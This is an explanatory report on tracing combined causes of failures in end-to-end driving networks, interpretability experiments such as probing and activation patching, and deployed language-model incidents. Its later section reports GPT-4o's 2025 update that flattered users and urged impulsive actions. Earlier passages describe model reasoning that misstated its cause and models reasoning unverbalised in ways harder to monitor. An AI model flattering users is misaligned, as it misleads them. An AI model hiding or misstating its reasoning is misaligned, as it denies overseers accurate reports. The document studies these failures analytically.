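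UniAD also has one interface of the older kind, between the network and a separate routine that moves the network's proposed path away from places where it expects other road users to be. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that this routine lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of paths crossing a kerb from 1.72% to 7.83%. They could measure this trade-off because the routine is easy to switch off.

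The second design uses readable outputs in training but can drive without them. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the cameras feed a shared set of features, a grid of numbers representing the scene from above. The planner uses only these features, a route command and data about the car's own motion. Other parts use the same features to draw a map and forecast movement, but they send nothing to the planner. Engineers can switch these parts off while the car is driving, or run them occasionally for display or safety checks.

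Vision-language-action models start from a model trained on images and text. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two arrangements. In one, a slow language model makes a high-level plan and a faster program controls the car. In the other, a single model goes directly from its inputs to actions. Some of these models also write out their reasoning, which looks like the log that the other designs lack but can be wrong about why the model acted. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that slowed safely when a vehicle cut in, then gave low clearance under an overpass as its reason, although there was no clearance problem.

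Car companies have published some details of their own designs. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes Xiaomi-Drive-o1, which adds modules for perception, causation, value and world modelling to the part that chooses actions. It chooses how to use several of these modules for each decision, which cut its rate of close encounters from 30.8% to 23.7%. An investigator may therefore find that the relevant module wasn't running when a failure happened. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto has tested an in-house end-to-end model trained on 3 million scenes, but *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reveals little about how the model's parts connect. The software in cars that people have bought may also differ from the version tested, so research papers are weak evidence about it.

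| Step in an investigation | UniAD and VAD | PARA-Drive | Vision-language-action models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read what the network detected and forecast | Yes | Yes, if someone runs the optional parts | Only if the model outputs it |
| Correct a detection and rerun the planner | Only partly, because the planner uses queries | No, because the planner never receives detections | Only if the actions depend on a readable output |
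| Change the scene and rerun the drive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make the car follow its planned path exactly | Yes | Yes | Only if the model outputs a path |

### Why correcting one part may no longer work

Suppose a car with PARA-Drive's design hits the man on the mobility scooter, and the recording shows that the car labelled him a pedestrian. Engineers could correct the label and rerun the drive, but the planner would produce the same path because it never received the label. The wrong label is a clue that something was wrong with the shared features, not a cause of the collision. In UniAD, the planner receives both queries and shared features, so correcting only the queries would leave the old information in the features.

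Ideal replacement also requires a correct value to substitute. A simulator can supply the man's true position, but nobody knows what each number in a query should be, because the numbers have meaning only inside that network. Engineers can copy values from another run of the network, but that is a different kind of experiment. They also can't just give the planner readable boxes instead of queries. When Weng and colleagues removed the shared features from the planner's input, its average collision rate was 0.14% with forecasting queries and 0.97% with boxes, because the boxes left out information that the planner needed.

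Joint training also makes masking more likely, because the planner can learn to compensate for the detector's consistent errors. Modular systems can contain such offsetting errors by accident, but joint training can create them whenever they improve the training score.

The parts can also substitute for each other. PARA-Drive has one part that forecasts each road user's path and another that forecasts which areas will be occupied. Leaving either task out of training roughly tripled the collision rate, from 0.20% to at least 0.60%. But when Weng and colleagues also connected the planner directly to the remaining part, the rate fell to 0.25% or less. A test that removes one part therefore measures its importance only for the way the other parts are connected in that test.

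In some networks, a "perception error" may not be a separate event. *UniTeD* (2026) describes a network that generates the map, the other road users and the car's own path in a single process. If a car using this network hit the man, there might be no moment when perception had already produced a wrong result and planning had not yet begun.

Networks with distinct stages have a milder version of this problem. Tang and colleagues point out that VAD derives both the objects and the map from the same features, and that the objects and map then affect the forecasts and the plan. A fault in those features could corrupt both the label and the plan. In the recording, it would look as if the wrong label had caused the bad plan, when the faulty features had caused both errors.

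### Did the planner use the cameras?

Li and colleagues tested whether VAD's plans depended on its camera images. They ran an open-loop test on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, so the network's plans did not affect what happened next. The network plans a path for the next three seconds, and the main score is the distance between that path and the one the human driver took.

| Input to VAD | Average error | Collision rate | Detection score |
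|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 45.5 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 0 |
| Normal images, speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 45.5 |
| Normal images, speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 45.5 |

With blank images the network detected nothing, yet its average error grew by only nine centimetres. A wrong speed reading ruined the plan even though detection still worked. This is mainly because the car is driving straight in 73.9% of the data, so continuing at the same speed is usually close to what the driver did. A small network given only the driving command and the car's speed, acceleration and heading, without camera input, had an average error of 0.35 metres.

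The collision rate rose by more than half with blank images, so the cameras contributed something. The test also used a version of VAD whose planner receives the car's speed directly. Open-loop tests can expose the shortcut if researchers choose harder moments. In 686 frames where the car was commanded to do something other than keep straight, Weng and colleagues found a collision rate of 0.94% for a similar network without cameras and 0.14% for PARA-Drive.

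The difference is much clearer in closed-loop tests, where the car's actions affect the situations it faces next. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports these results on Bench2Drive, a simulated test with 220 routes.

| System | Average open-loop error | Closed-loop success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP, which has no camera input | 3.64 m | 0% |
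| VAD | 0.91 m | 15.00% |
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 16.36% |
| TCP-traj | 1.70 m | 30.00% |
| Huang and colleagues' system | 0.77 m | 48.64% |

A car can't drive these routes using only its speed reading. But among the systems with cameras, a low open-loop error predicts success poorly. TCP-traj had more than twice UniAD's error but almost twice its success rate.

The blank-image result means that a crash investigator can find a perception error that made no difference to the outcome. If the network missed the scooter but its planner would have continued at the same speed even with a correct detection, fixing the detection alone would not prevent the collision. The missed detection and the planner's failure to respond to the scene would then be redundant causes, as in the lorry crash. Engineers can check for this by removing the man from the images and seeing whether the planned path changes.

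### Causal confusion

The speed shortcut is an example of causal confusion, in which a system that learns by imitation bases its actions on something that merely accompanies the right action. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to a 2019 paper by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, which used the example of a brake indicator light. In recordings, the light is on whenever the driver brakes, so a network can predict braking very well from the light. But when the network is driving, the light comes on only if the network has already braked, so it may never start to brake, and the extra information makes it drive worse.

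Huang and colleagues blame the training targets. Human drivers stray from the middle of the lane for reasons the cameras can't show, and a network trained to copy them may link these movements to something irrelevant. Their method replaces the recorded path with the lane's centre line where the two are close, trains the network to choose a lane, and penalises plans that overlap other road users' forecast positions. In merging and overtaking tests, it succeeded 54.17% of the time, compared with 14.89% for a similar network that learned only by imitation.

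One version of the system didn't imitate recorded paths. Its average open-loop error was 2.89 metres, compared with 0.87 for pure imitation, but it succeeded more than twice as often. That is a large improvement in driving, though it doesn't directly measure whether the network relied less on irrelevant cues. The new training targets also come from the network's own perception, so perception errors could affect what the planner learns.

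Tang and colleagues change the network itself by grouping VAD's internal queries into typical driving contexts and subtracting from each query the part that the context alone would predict. With the speed reading set to zero, the average error rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres in the new network and from 0.74 to 6.94 metres in the original, about a ninefold increase in both cases. In Bench2Drive, the change raised the success rate only from 14.18% to 19.42%, so most attempts still failed, whatever the cause.

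### Auditing a planner one object at a time

Both of those methods require retraining. Guo and colleagues, from the carmaker Geely's research institute, instead audit a planner that is already trained, looking for objects that influence the plan but shouldn't. The audit has three steps:

1. It removes one detected object's query, reruns only the planning part and measures how far the planned path moves. Dividing this by the largest movement that any object in the frame causes gives the object's influence, Iᵢ, which runs from 0 to 1.
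2. It calculates the object's physical relevance, ρᵢ = cᵢ × max(πᵢ, τᵢ) × ωᵢ. Here cᵢ is the detector's confidence, πᵢ is how far the object overlaps the car's route, τᵢ is how soon the two could collide, and ωᵢ is a weight for the type of object.
3. It calculates Iᵢ × (1 − ρᵢ) and flags the object if the result is above 0.5. It never flags an object whose relevance is 0.6 or more.

Guo and colleagues applied the audit to SparseDrive, a public planner, using 81 frames and 4,016 detected objects. Removing a physically relevant object changed the plan by 4.6% on average, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%, a ratio of 9.46. However, removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average. They conclude that the planner mostly relies on the right objects but sometimes relies heavily on a wrong one. The second claim is less well supported,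 because they compare the largest effect among dozens of irrelevant objects with the average effect of relevant ones.

The audit's reported accuracy comes from a different test, on 400 synthetic scenes, in which it achieved an F1 score of 0.92 and the next-best method scored 0.50. The planner in those scenes was a simple program that the researchers had written to brake for mailboxes, and for billboards in sunny weather. They therefore knew which objects the audit should flag, which isn't known for real recordings.

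Suppressing the flagged objects in SparseDrive raised the average open-loop error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from zero to 0.08%. The researchers take these small changes as evidence that open-loop scores can't detect a change in causal reliance. The changes would also fit a simpler explanation, that some of the flagged objects were slightly useful. An object outside the car's route may still carry information. For example, a van stopped at a crossing in the next lane may be hiding a pedestrian.

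The first step is useful to an investigator even without the relevance score, because it applies the but-for test to each object's effect on the plan. Like any but-for test, it can miss redundant causes, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can miss a shortcut that relies on many objects but only a little on each. The first step also can't test an object that the detector missed.

### Classifying causes by scene

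Investigators can avoid having to separate modules by asking which feature of the scene caused a failure. Ma and colleagues asked experts to explain 27 planning failures, then used the language model GPT-4o to extract keywords from the explanations. The keywords fell into three groups, which they called foreground, background and weather. For each new failure, their system gives GPT-4o the camera images with the planned path drawn on them and asks whether each of the three was responsible. The system then generates training videos of similar scenes.

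The classification did help in choosing training data. UniAD's collision rate was 0.31% after training with generated videos alone and 0.19% when the analysis of causes guided which videos to generate. The headline claim that the system corrected 62.5% of failures is harder to support. In the case study, failures fell from 22 to 14 over three rounds, a drop of 36%, and four of the 14 were new. The last round began with 16 failures and ten of them remained at the end, so 62.5% is the share that the round did not correct.

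The study also never tested whether the causes in GPT-4o's explanations produced the failures. One explanation listed a slippery road and poor visibility as causes of a collision. Loss of grip couldn't have been a cause, because the study counts a failure when the planned path would have hit something in a recorded scene, and that calculation doesn't involve the tyres' grip. Poor visibility could have been a cause, and engineers could check by generating the same scene in clear weather and running the planner again.

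Scene factors work with any of the three designs, and engineers can use them to decide what kind of data to collect. They can also reveal a common cause, such as rain, that engineers searching module by module might treat as several separate errors. But they don't show what to repair inside the system. In the scooter collision, "foreground" would cover both the missing label and the wrong forecast, because both concern the man on the scooter, and none of the categories would cover the late braking.

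### What end-to-end design removes

Supporters of end-to-end design can reply that hand-built interfaces cause many of the errors that investigators can easily trace. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists handcrafted filters among the weaknesses of modular systems. A network without Apollo's bad filter or Uber's rule about discarding tracking history can't fail in quite the same way.

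That is a good argument about those particular errors, but it doesn't show that fewer errors will combine overall. A network can learn shortcuts of its own, and engineers can't find them by reading the code, as they could with Apollo's filter.

Engineers can also keep some interfaces. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes a system that applies trained detectors to the features an end-to-end driver uses, then combines the results with laser data to produce a readable account of the scene. This account can show that the features contained information about the man on the scooter, but not that the planner used it.

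A partial interface is more useful to an investigator if something in the car depends on it. Suppose a separate safety check brakes whenever the planned path crosses a detected person's forecast position. If the car still hit the man, engineers could give the check his true position and path, rerun the drive and see whether it would have stopped the car in time. They could do this even if the planner remained opaque.

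## Can experiments inside a network separate the causes?

An end-to-end network may not output a forecast that people can read, but it still computes many internal numbers, called activations, between the sensor data and the planned path. Researchers can record or overwrite these activations while the network runs. After the scooter collision, engineers could look for a forecast of the man's movement among the activations, change it, and see whether the planned path changes too.

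### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one quantity from a network's activations. To read where a nearby vehicle will be in one second, they would take these steps:

1. Run the driving network on many recorded scenes and save the activations from one layer, or stage of the calculation.
2. Note where the vehicle really was one second after each saved moment.
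3. Train the probe to work out that position from the saved activations, leaving the driving network unchanged.
4. Test the probe on new scenes.

Most probes are linear, so they only compute a weighted sum of the activations. A probe this simple can't do much forecasting of its own, but it may still succeed because the position is easy to guess from the network's input. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a second probe on the raw input and measured how much better the probe on the activations did.

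Even a large improvement shows only that the information is present. The activations might contain an accurate forecast of the man's path because another part of the network uses it to draw a display, even if the planner doesn't use it. The probe would then recover the right forecast even though the car still hit him. A failed probe is inconclusive too, since the information may be there in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

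*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between probing, which finds correlations, and overwriting activations, which it describes as a way to make "definitive causal claims". Overwriting does test cause and effect, but "definitive" is too strong because the result can depend on the replacement values and on which run researchers start from.

### Overwriting activations

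In ablation, researchers run the network normally, run it again on the same input with one part's activations overwritten, and compare the outputs. There are three common replacements:

- **Zero:** They set the activations to zero. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network.
- **Average:** They use the part's average activations over many inputs, which removes whatever was particular to this one.
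- **Resampled:** They copy the part's activations from a run on a different input.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and averages both push a network too far from activations it could produce, which favours the third option. For example, an average of turning left and turning right may not correspond to any manoeuvre.

Activation patching makes the replacement more precise by choosing the other input carefully. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

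1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the second prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the first prompt, but overwrite one part's activations with the saved ones.
4. See how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for each part of interest.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Comparing the original prompt with one about the Louvre reveals the parts that handle the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian version reveals the parts that handle the language. Engineers studying the scooter collision could compare two simulated scenes that differ only in whether the man rides a scooter or walks. They would miss any part that behaved identically in both scenes, even if it had contributed to the crash.

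### Why one direction is not enough

Patching can restore a part of the network by copying its activations from a good run into a bad one, or corrupt it by copying them from a bad run into a good one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different tests, and two small cases show why.

In each case, a network decides whether to brake using two internal signals, A and B. Both signals are right in the good run and wrong in the bad run.

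| Experiment | The network needs both signals | Either signal is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A in the good run | Doesn't brake | Still brakes |
| Restore A in the bad run | Still doesn't brake | Brakes |
| Corrupt both in the good run | Doesn't brake | Doesn't brake |
| Restore both in the bad run | Brakes | Brakes |

If the network needs both signals to brake, either error alone prevents braking, so the two errors are redundant causes of the failure, as in the lorry crash. If one signal is enough to make it brake, it fails only when both signals are wrong, so the errors are joint causes, as in the scooter collision.

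A crash investigator starts with a bad run and will naturally try to restore one part at a time, as ideal replacement does with modules. This finds joint causes but misses redundant ones. Corrupting one part at a time in a good run misses joint causes instead. Using both methods also helps to distinguish a signal the network needs from an irrelevant one. Restoring either signal alone does nothing, but the car fails to brake only when the needed one is corrupted.

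Both tests miss some combinations of causes. If the outcome depends on the majority of three signals, corrupting one in a good run leaves two right, and restoring one in a bad run leaves two wrong. Neither experiment changes the outcome, so investigators would have to change the signals in pairs to discover that any of them mattered.

Restoring a late part of the network can also fix a failure that began earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a late part's activations from a good run already reflect correct values from every earlier part. In the scooter case, restoring the forecast could therefore repair the plan even though the error began with the label. To find out which connection matters, researchers can use path patching, which changes only what one part sends to one other part.

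### Measuring the interaction

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how much the two directions disagree. Let Y(r, m) be the network's score when the part under test has its activations from run m and the rest of the network starts from run r, where g is the good run and b the bad one:

- Effect of restoring = Y(b, g) − Y(b, b)
- Effect of corrupting = Y(g, g) − Y(g, b)
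- Interaction = effect of corrupting − effect of restoring

If braking scores 1 and not braking scores 0, the interaction is 1 when braking requires both signals and −1 when either one is enough. It is 0 when the part's effect simply adds to everything else.

They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, units that move information between words. The task was to finish a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names as the giver of a drink. The right answer is the other person's name, and the score measured how strongly the model favored it over the repeated name. Restoring one head raised the score by 2.575, more than any other head. Corrupting the same head lowered the score by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern, with all nine ranking in the top 26 when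 corrupted but only one when restored.

The two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.996, on a grammar task in which the good and bad prompts differed by one word. The correlation was 0.509 on the name task and 0.15 on the same task in a larger version of GPT-2. But very similar prompts also hid some of the heads that detect repetition, because both prompts contained a repeated name. Engineers who compare a crash with the most similar safe run they can find could likewise miss the role of a wrong label if both runs contain it.

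Scores for single heads also failed to predict the effects of groups. One head lowered the score by 0.36 in the normal model but raised it by 0.24 after the researchers ablated the group of heads that usually supplies the name. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the score by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered it by 4.75. The other heads therefore reduced the score when those 26 were ablated, although they improved it when the 26 were working.

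Testing every pair of heads in this small model would take 10,296 experiments, and testing every group of three would take 487,344. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead search for important connections twice, once by corrupting connections and once by restoring them, and then compare the lists. A connection found only by corrupting probably belongs to a set that the model needs in full, and one found only by restoring probably has a substitute. A connection found by both searches probably has an effect that adds to the effects of the others.

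To check this, they removed one or two connections at a time from GPT-2. Where the model supposedly needed every connection, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Where they expected one connection to substitute for another, removing one did little damage. Where the effects supposedly add up, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The sorting works only if the two searches are about equally strict, since otherwise a connection can appear on one list just because that list is longer. It also doesn't identify every combination that matters, only the type of each connection, so investigators would still need to test the likely pairs.

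### Does correcting a forecast repair the plan?

Jeon and colleagues ran such an experiment on driving networks in June 2026. They compared three:

- A behaviour cloning network learned to copy human drivers' actions.
- A reinforcement learning network learned by trial and error in a simulator.
- SMART, an existing imitation learning network, forecasts the paths of many vehicles at once. The researchers treated one vehicle as the self-driving car and its nearest neighbour as the other vehicle.

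All three learned from Waymo's dataset of recorded traffic. They receive data about vehicles and roads, not camera images, so the experiment covers prediction and planning but not perception.

The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, and trained probes to read which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. A linear probe has a set of weights for each square, and adding those weights to the vehicle's activations pushes the internal forecast towards that square:

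g′ = g + (α / |S|) Σ wₛ

Here g is the vehicle's activations, α is the edit's strength, and wₛ are the weights for the chosen square at forecast time s. The sum runs over all |S| forecast times. After each edit, another probe read the car's own planned path from the network's later activations.

In some scenes they perturbed a forecast, for instance by moving another vehicle into the car's intended path, and checked whether the plan adapted. In others they replaced a wrong forecast with the vehicle's true movement and checked whether a faulty plan improved. They labelled 100 scenes for each network and discarded unsuitable ones, such as those with no other vehicle, leaving 59, 58 and 64 scenes for the three networks.

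| Network | Plan adapted to a perturbed forecast | Plan recovered after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 (65%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 (60%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| SMART | 33 of 51 (65%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All three | 93 of 147 (63%) | 20 of 34 (59%) |

Correcting the forecast repaired 59% of the faulty plans. This is good evidence that the plans depend on something the probes detect as a forecast. A successful probe alone could not have shown this. The results don't show that reinforcement learning produces plans that are easier to repair, because five successes out of five are consistent with a true success rate as low as 48%.

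The type of change mattered as well. The behaviour cloning network changed its route in 20 of 23 perturbed scenes but sped up in only 4 of the 15 where it should have. The reinforcement learning network changed its route in 12 of 21 and sped up in 11 of 16.

There are several possible reasons why 14 plans did not recover. The planner might have had its own error, making the two errors redundant causes. The edit might have been too weak, or the network might have taken its forecast from somewhere else. In two failures that Jeon and colleagues illustrate, SMART's plan turned in the wrong direction after they corrected the forecast, which might be a case of masking. They would have had to edit a second signal to separate these explanations. They also made only one kind of edit in each scene, so no scene went through the full two-direction test.

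"Repaired" here refers only to the new plan that the researchers read with a probe. They did not let the car drive it. Their squares are also much wider than a traffic lane, so the man on the scooter could roll from the kerb into the car's path without changing squares. In the behaviour cloning network, the probes for other vehicles were weak, with F1 scores below 10%, compared with more than 50% for the car's own path. An edit based on a weak probe may change more than the forecast.

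A comparison with random edits would help rule that out. Jeon and colleagues show a few random edits, including two that left the plan unchanged and one that made it zigzag, but they don't report a success rate for them.

The probes also suggested a timing problem. Before simulated collisions, the signal for nearby vehicles became clearly stronger only in the last second, too late to avoid them. Engineers could test whether this delay caused the collisions by inserting the right forecast two or three seconds earlier and letting the simulated car drive on.

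### Removing objects from the picture

An investigator can also change the scene and watch what happens inside the network. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia. They used an image generator to replace one object at a time with plausible background in 210 front-camera images. For each of about 3,000 edits, they measured how far the model's average planned path moved.

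Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. But the most influential object in a scene was often a strange one, in one case a tennis racket. The rankings were also unstable. When the test was repeated with different random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there, and 5.7% of all objects kept exactly the same rank.

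Panda and colleagues infer that the model combines cues from several objects. A person on a crossing and two red lights all mean that the car should stop, so removing one may change little. This is the case where either signal is enough, and they could test for it by removing two objects at once. However, random variation in the model's output could also reshuffle the rankings, and they don't report how much the path varies between runs on the same unedited image. They also blanked out every other camera and gave the model a single still image, so its input was unusual throughout.

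They then compared the activations for each original image with those for its edited version, mainly at the point where the language model passes its results to the path planner. For about 17% of the removals, the activations there changed less than the median, but the effect on path accuracy was above the median. They suggest that the influence of these removals took another route. They also found that the path planner greatly amplifies small differences, which could explain the same result.

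Activation patching could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would copy the activations at that point from the original run into the edited run. If this restored the original path, the influence had passed through that point. If it didn't, at least some of the influence had gone elsewhere. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements can't identify which internal calculations caused the change.

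### When later layers compensate

An ablation can make an important part look unimportant because other parts compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer in a language model caused a later layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts during training and so might be expected to teach a network to compensate.

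The compensation is usually incomplete. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, it made up for about 70% of the lost effect in that study. At that rate, if a layer added 10 points to the score of the right answer, ablating it would lower the score by only about 3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured individual heads in a model with about a billion parameters, using a million tokens (words or parts of words). It found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but ablating them still caused a small, noticeable loss.

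Later work also found that some heads classed as backups don't act as backups. Earlier researchers had given that label to eight GPT-2 heads because each noticeably affected the answer once the main heads were ablated. Four of the eight behaved much like the main heads, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were ablated. Another head, whose job was less similar to that of the main heads, did act as a backup, and its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when they were ablated.

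Self-repair is another case of pre-emption, with the main head corresponding to Suzy's rock and the backup head to Billy's. Ablating the main head is a but-for test. It correctly shows that the output would have been much the same without that head, but it doesn't show which head produced the output. To find out, researchers can ablate the main head while holding the later parts of the network at their values from the original run, much as Halpern's revised definition allows.

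These findings come from language models. A driving network with several routes from detecting an object to braking could plausibly behave similarly, so an engineer who ablates a suspected cause and sees no change should check whether activity has increased elsewhere.

### Unnatural activations and average effects

Copying real activations is safer than inserting zeros, but it can still create a combination that no real scene would produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a value from a good run may be incompatible with the rest of a bad run. For example, a forecast made with the car travelling at 30 km/h might assume a different distance from the man than one made at 40 km/h. If engineers swap the forecasts and the plan changes, the mismatch could be the reason.

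It recommends looking for agreement among several experiments. Patching a part should restore the behaviour, and ablating that part should destroy the behaviour. The result should also hold on new examples, and patching unrelated parts should have no effect. Engineers could also vary the strength α of edits like those of Jeon and colleagues. A plan that changes smoothly under mild edits is better evidence than one that changes only under extreme ones.

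*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues against another common inference, in which researchers find that changing a set of parts alters behaviour on average and then describe that set as *the* mechanism. The experiment doesn't show that the behaviour needed those parts on a particular occasion, or that no other set could have produced it. After a crash, patching results averaged over hundreds of drives can therefore suggest where to look, but engineers have to repeat the experiment on the drive that failed.

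### Can written reasoning identify the cause?

The written reasoning of vision-language-action models is much easier to read than their activations, but Panda and colleagues point out that it doesn't by itself establish which objects influenced the path.

Engineers can test whether a model's stated reason explains its action. In the earlier example, the model slowed for a vehicle cutting in, but its stated explanation was a low overpass. Engineers could remove the vehicle and the overpass from the images one at a time and see whether the car still slowed. If the model produces its reasoning as text before it acts, they could also change the text and see whether the action changed. No change would suggest that the text had little influence, although the model might also have had the same information in another form.

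A model's written reasoning can also leave out factors that affected its output. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes growing concern at the AI company Anthropic that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The company found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An investigator therefore can't assume that an error had no effect just because the model's reasoning doesn't mention it.

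### How much of the network must investigators understand?

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how a network's parts interact to produce its behaviour. Lindsey says that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because of a growing need to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour in AI systems. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

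In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Part of the evidence comes from image networks. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design.

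If that is right, engineers will have a much better list of signals to test and may not need to rely on probes as weak as those in the driving study. But a neuron that clearly responds to mobility scooters may have had no effect on the plan in a particular crash. The experiments on the name task also show that a part's effect can reverse when other parts change. Engineers can investigate a crash without explaining the whole network, but they need to change the suspected signals separately and together, starting from both the crash and a comparable safe run.

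## How have failures of deployed language models been traced to combined causes?

When a deployed language model starts to behave badly, its developer can often test possible causes by undoing changes to the model's training, its instructions or the software that serves it to users, without experimenting on its activations. Published investigations from 2025 and 2026 show that undoing a change is fairly easy for instructions and serving software but much harder for training.

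### An update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Within days, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described a combination of causes instead. The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others.

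During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and trains the model to produce higher-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes to training raises the flattering answer's score by the same amount.

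| Changes included | Honest answer's lead if each change adds 1.2 points | Honest answer's lead if each change adds 1.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Any one | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Any two | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| All three | −0.6 | −1.8 |

If each change adds 1.2 points, removing any one of them restores the honest answer, so the three are joint causes. If each adds 1.6 points, engineers have to remove two. OpenAI usually tests many small changes independently, then combines them and tests the result. In either case, engineers following that procedure would find that each change is harmless alone and the combination is harmful, but they wouldn't learn how many changes to remove.

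OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so its separate tests of the changes could not have shown whether any one of them caused it. The changes "looked beneficial" on other measures. The new feedback signal alone might have made the model sycophantic, and the tests would have missed it. OpenAI also reported cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

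Withdrawing the update showed that something in it was responsible, since the earlier version gave more balanced answers. But like Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, it tested all the changes together, so it could not show what each one contributed. OpenAI did not report retraining the model with any one of the changes left out, so its account of how they combined is a plausible hypothesis.

Before starting the withdrawal, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by editing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This doesn't mean that the old instructions caused the problem, because a new instruction can counteract behavior that the model learned in training, just as a cautious planner can compensate for poor perception.

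The release process also contributed to the failure. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. If OpenAI had measured sycophancy or acted on the testers' doubts, it could have stopped the update before it reached most users, regardless of which training changes caused the problem.

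### Three overlapping bugs

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse and less consistent answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this looked at first like normal variation. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributed it to three bugs in the systems that serve the models:

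- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different length of input.
- A misconfiguration corrupted some of the models' output.
- A compiler error affected how the models selected likely next words on Google's TPU chips.

The bugs overlapped in time and in the models they affected. According to Anthropic's status page, quoted in Willison (2025), one bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August. A second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. The routing error peaked on 31 August, when it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

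A bad answer from Sonnet 4 that day could therefore have had at least two technical causes, or it could have been an ordinary language model mistake. The pattern was harder to see because Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and a compiler error for Google's chips can affect only the requests those chips handle. Two people could send the same question to the same model and get answers of different quality.

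When several bugs are active at once, a correct repair can also look like a failure. Suppose a routing error spoils 10% of a model's answers, a compiler error spoils another 5%, and a further 5% would have been poor anyway. Repairing the routing would cut the share of bad answers from 20% to 10%, but many users would still complain. An engineer who checked only whether the complaints had stopped might wrongly conclude that routing was not a cause.

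Sorting the complaints by model helps separate the bugs. For example, the status page listed the August routing problem only for Sonnet 4, so bad answers from Haiku 3.5 suggested another cause. Fixing the bugs separately provides a second check, because each fix should improve answers only where that bug was active.

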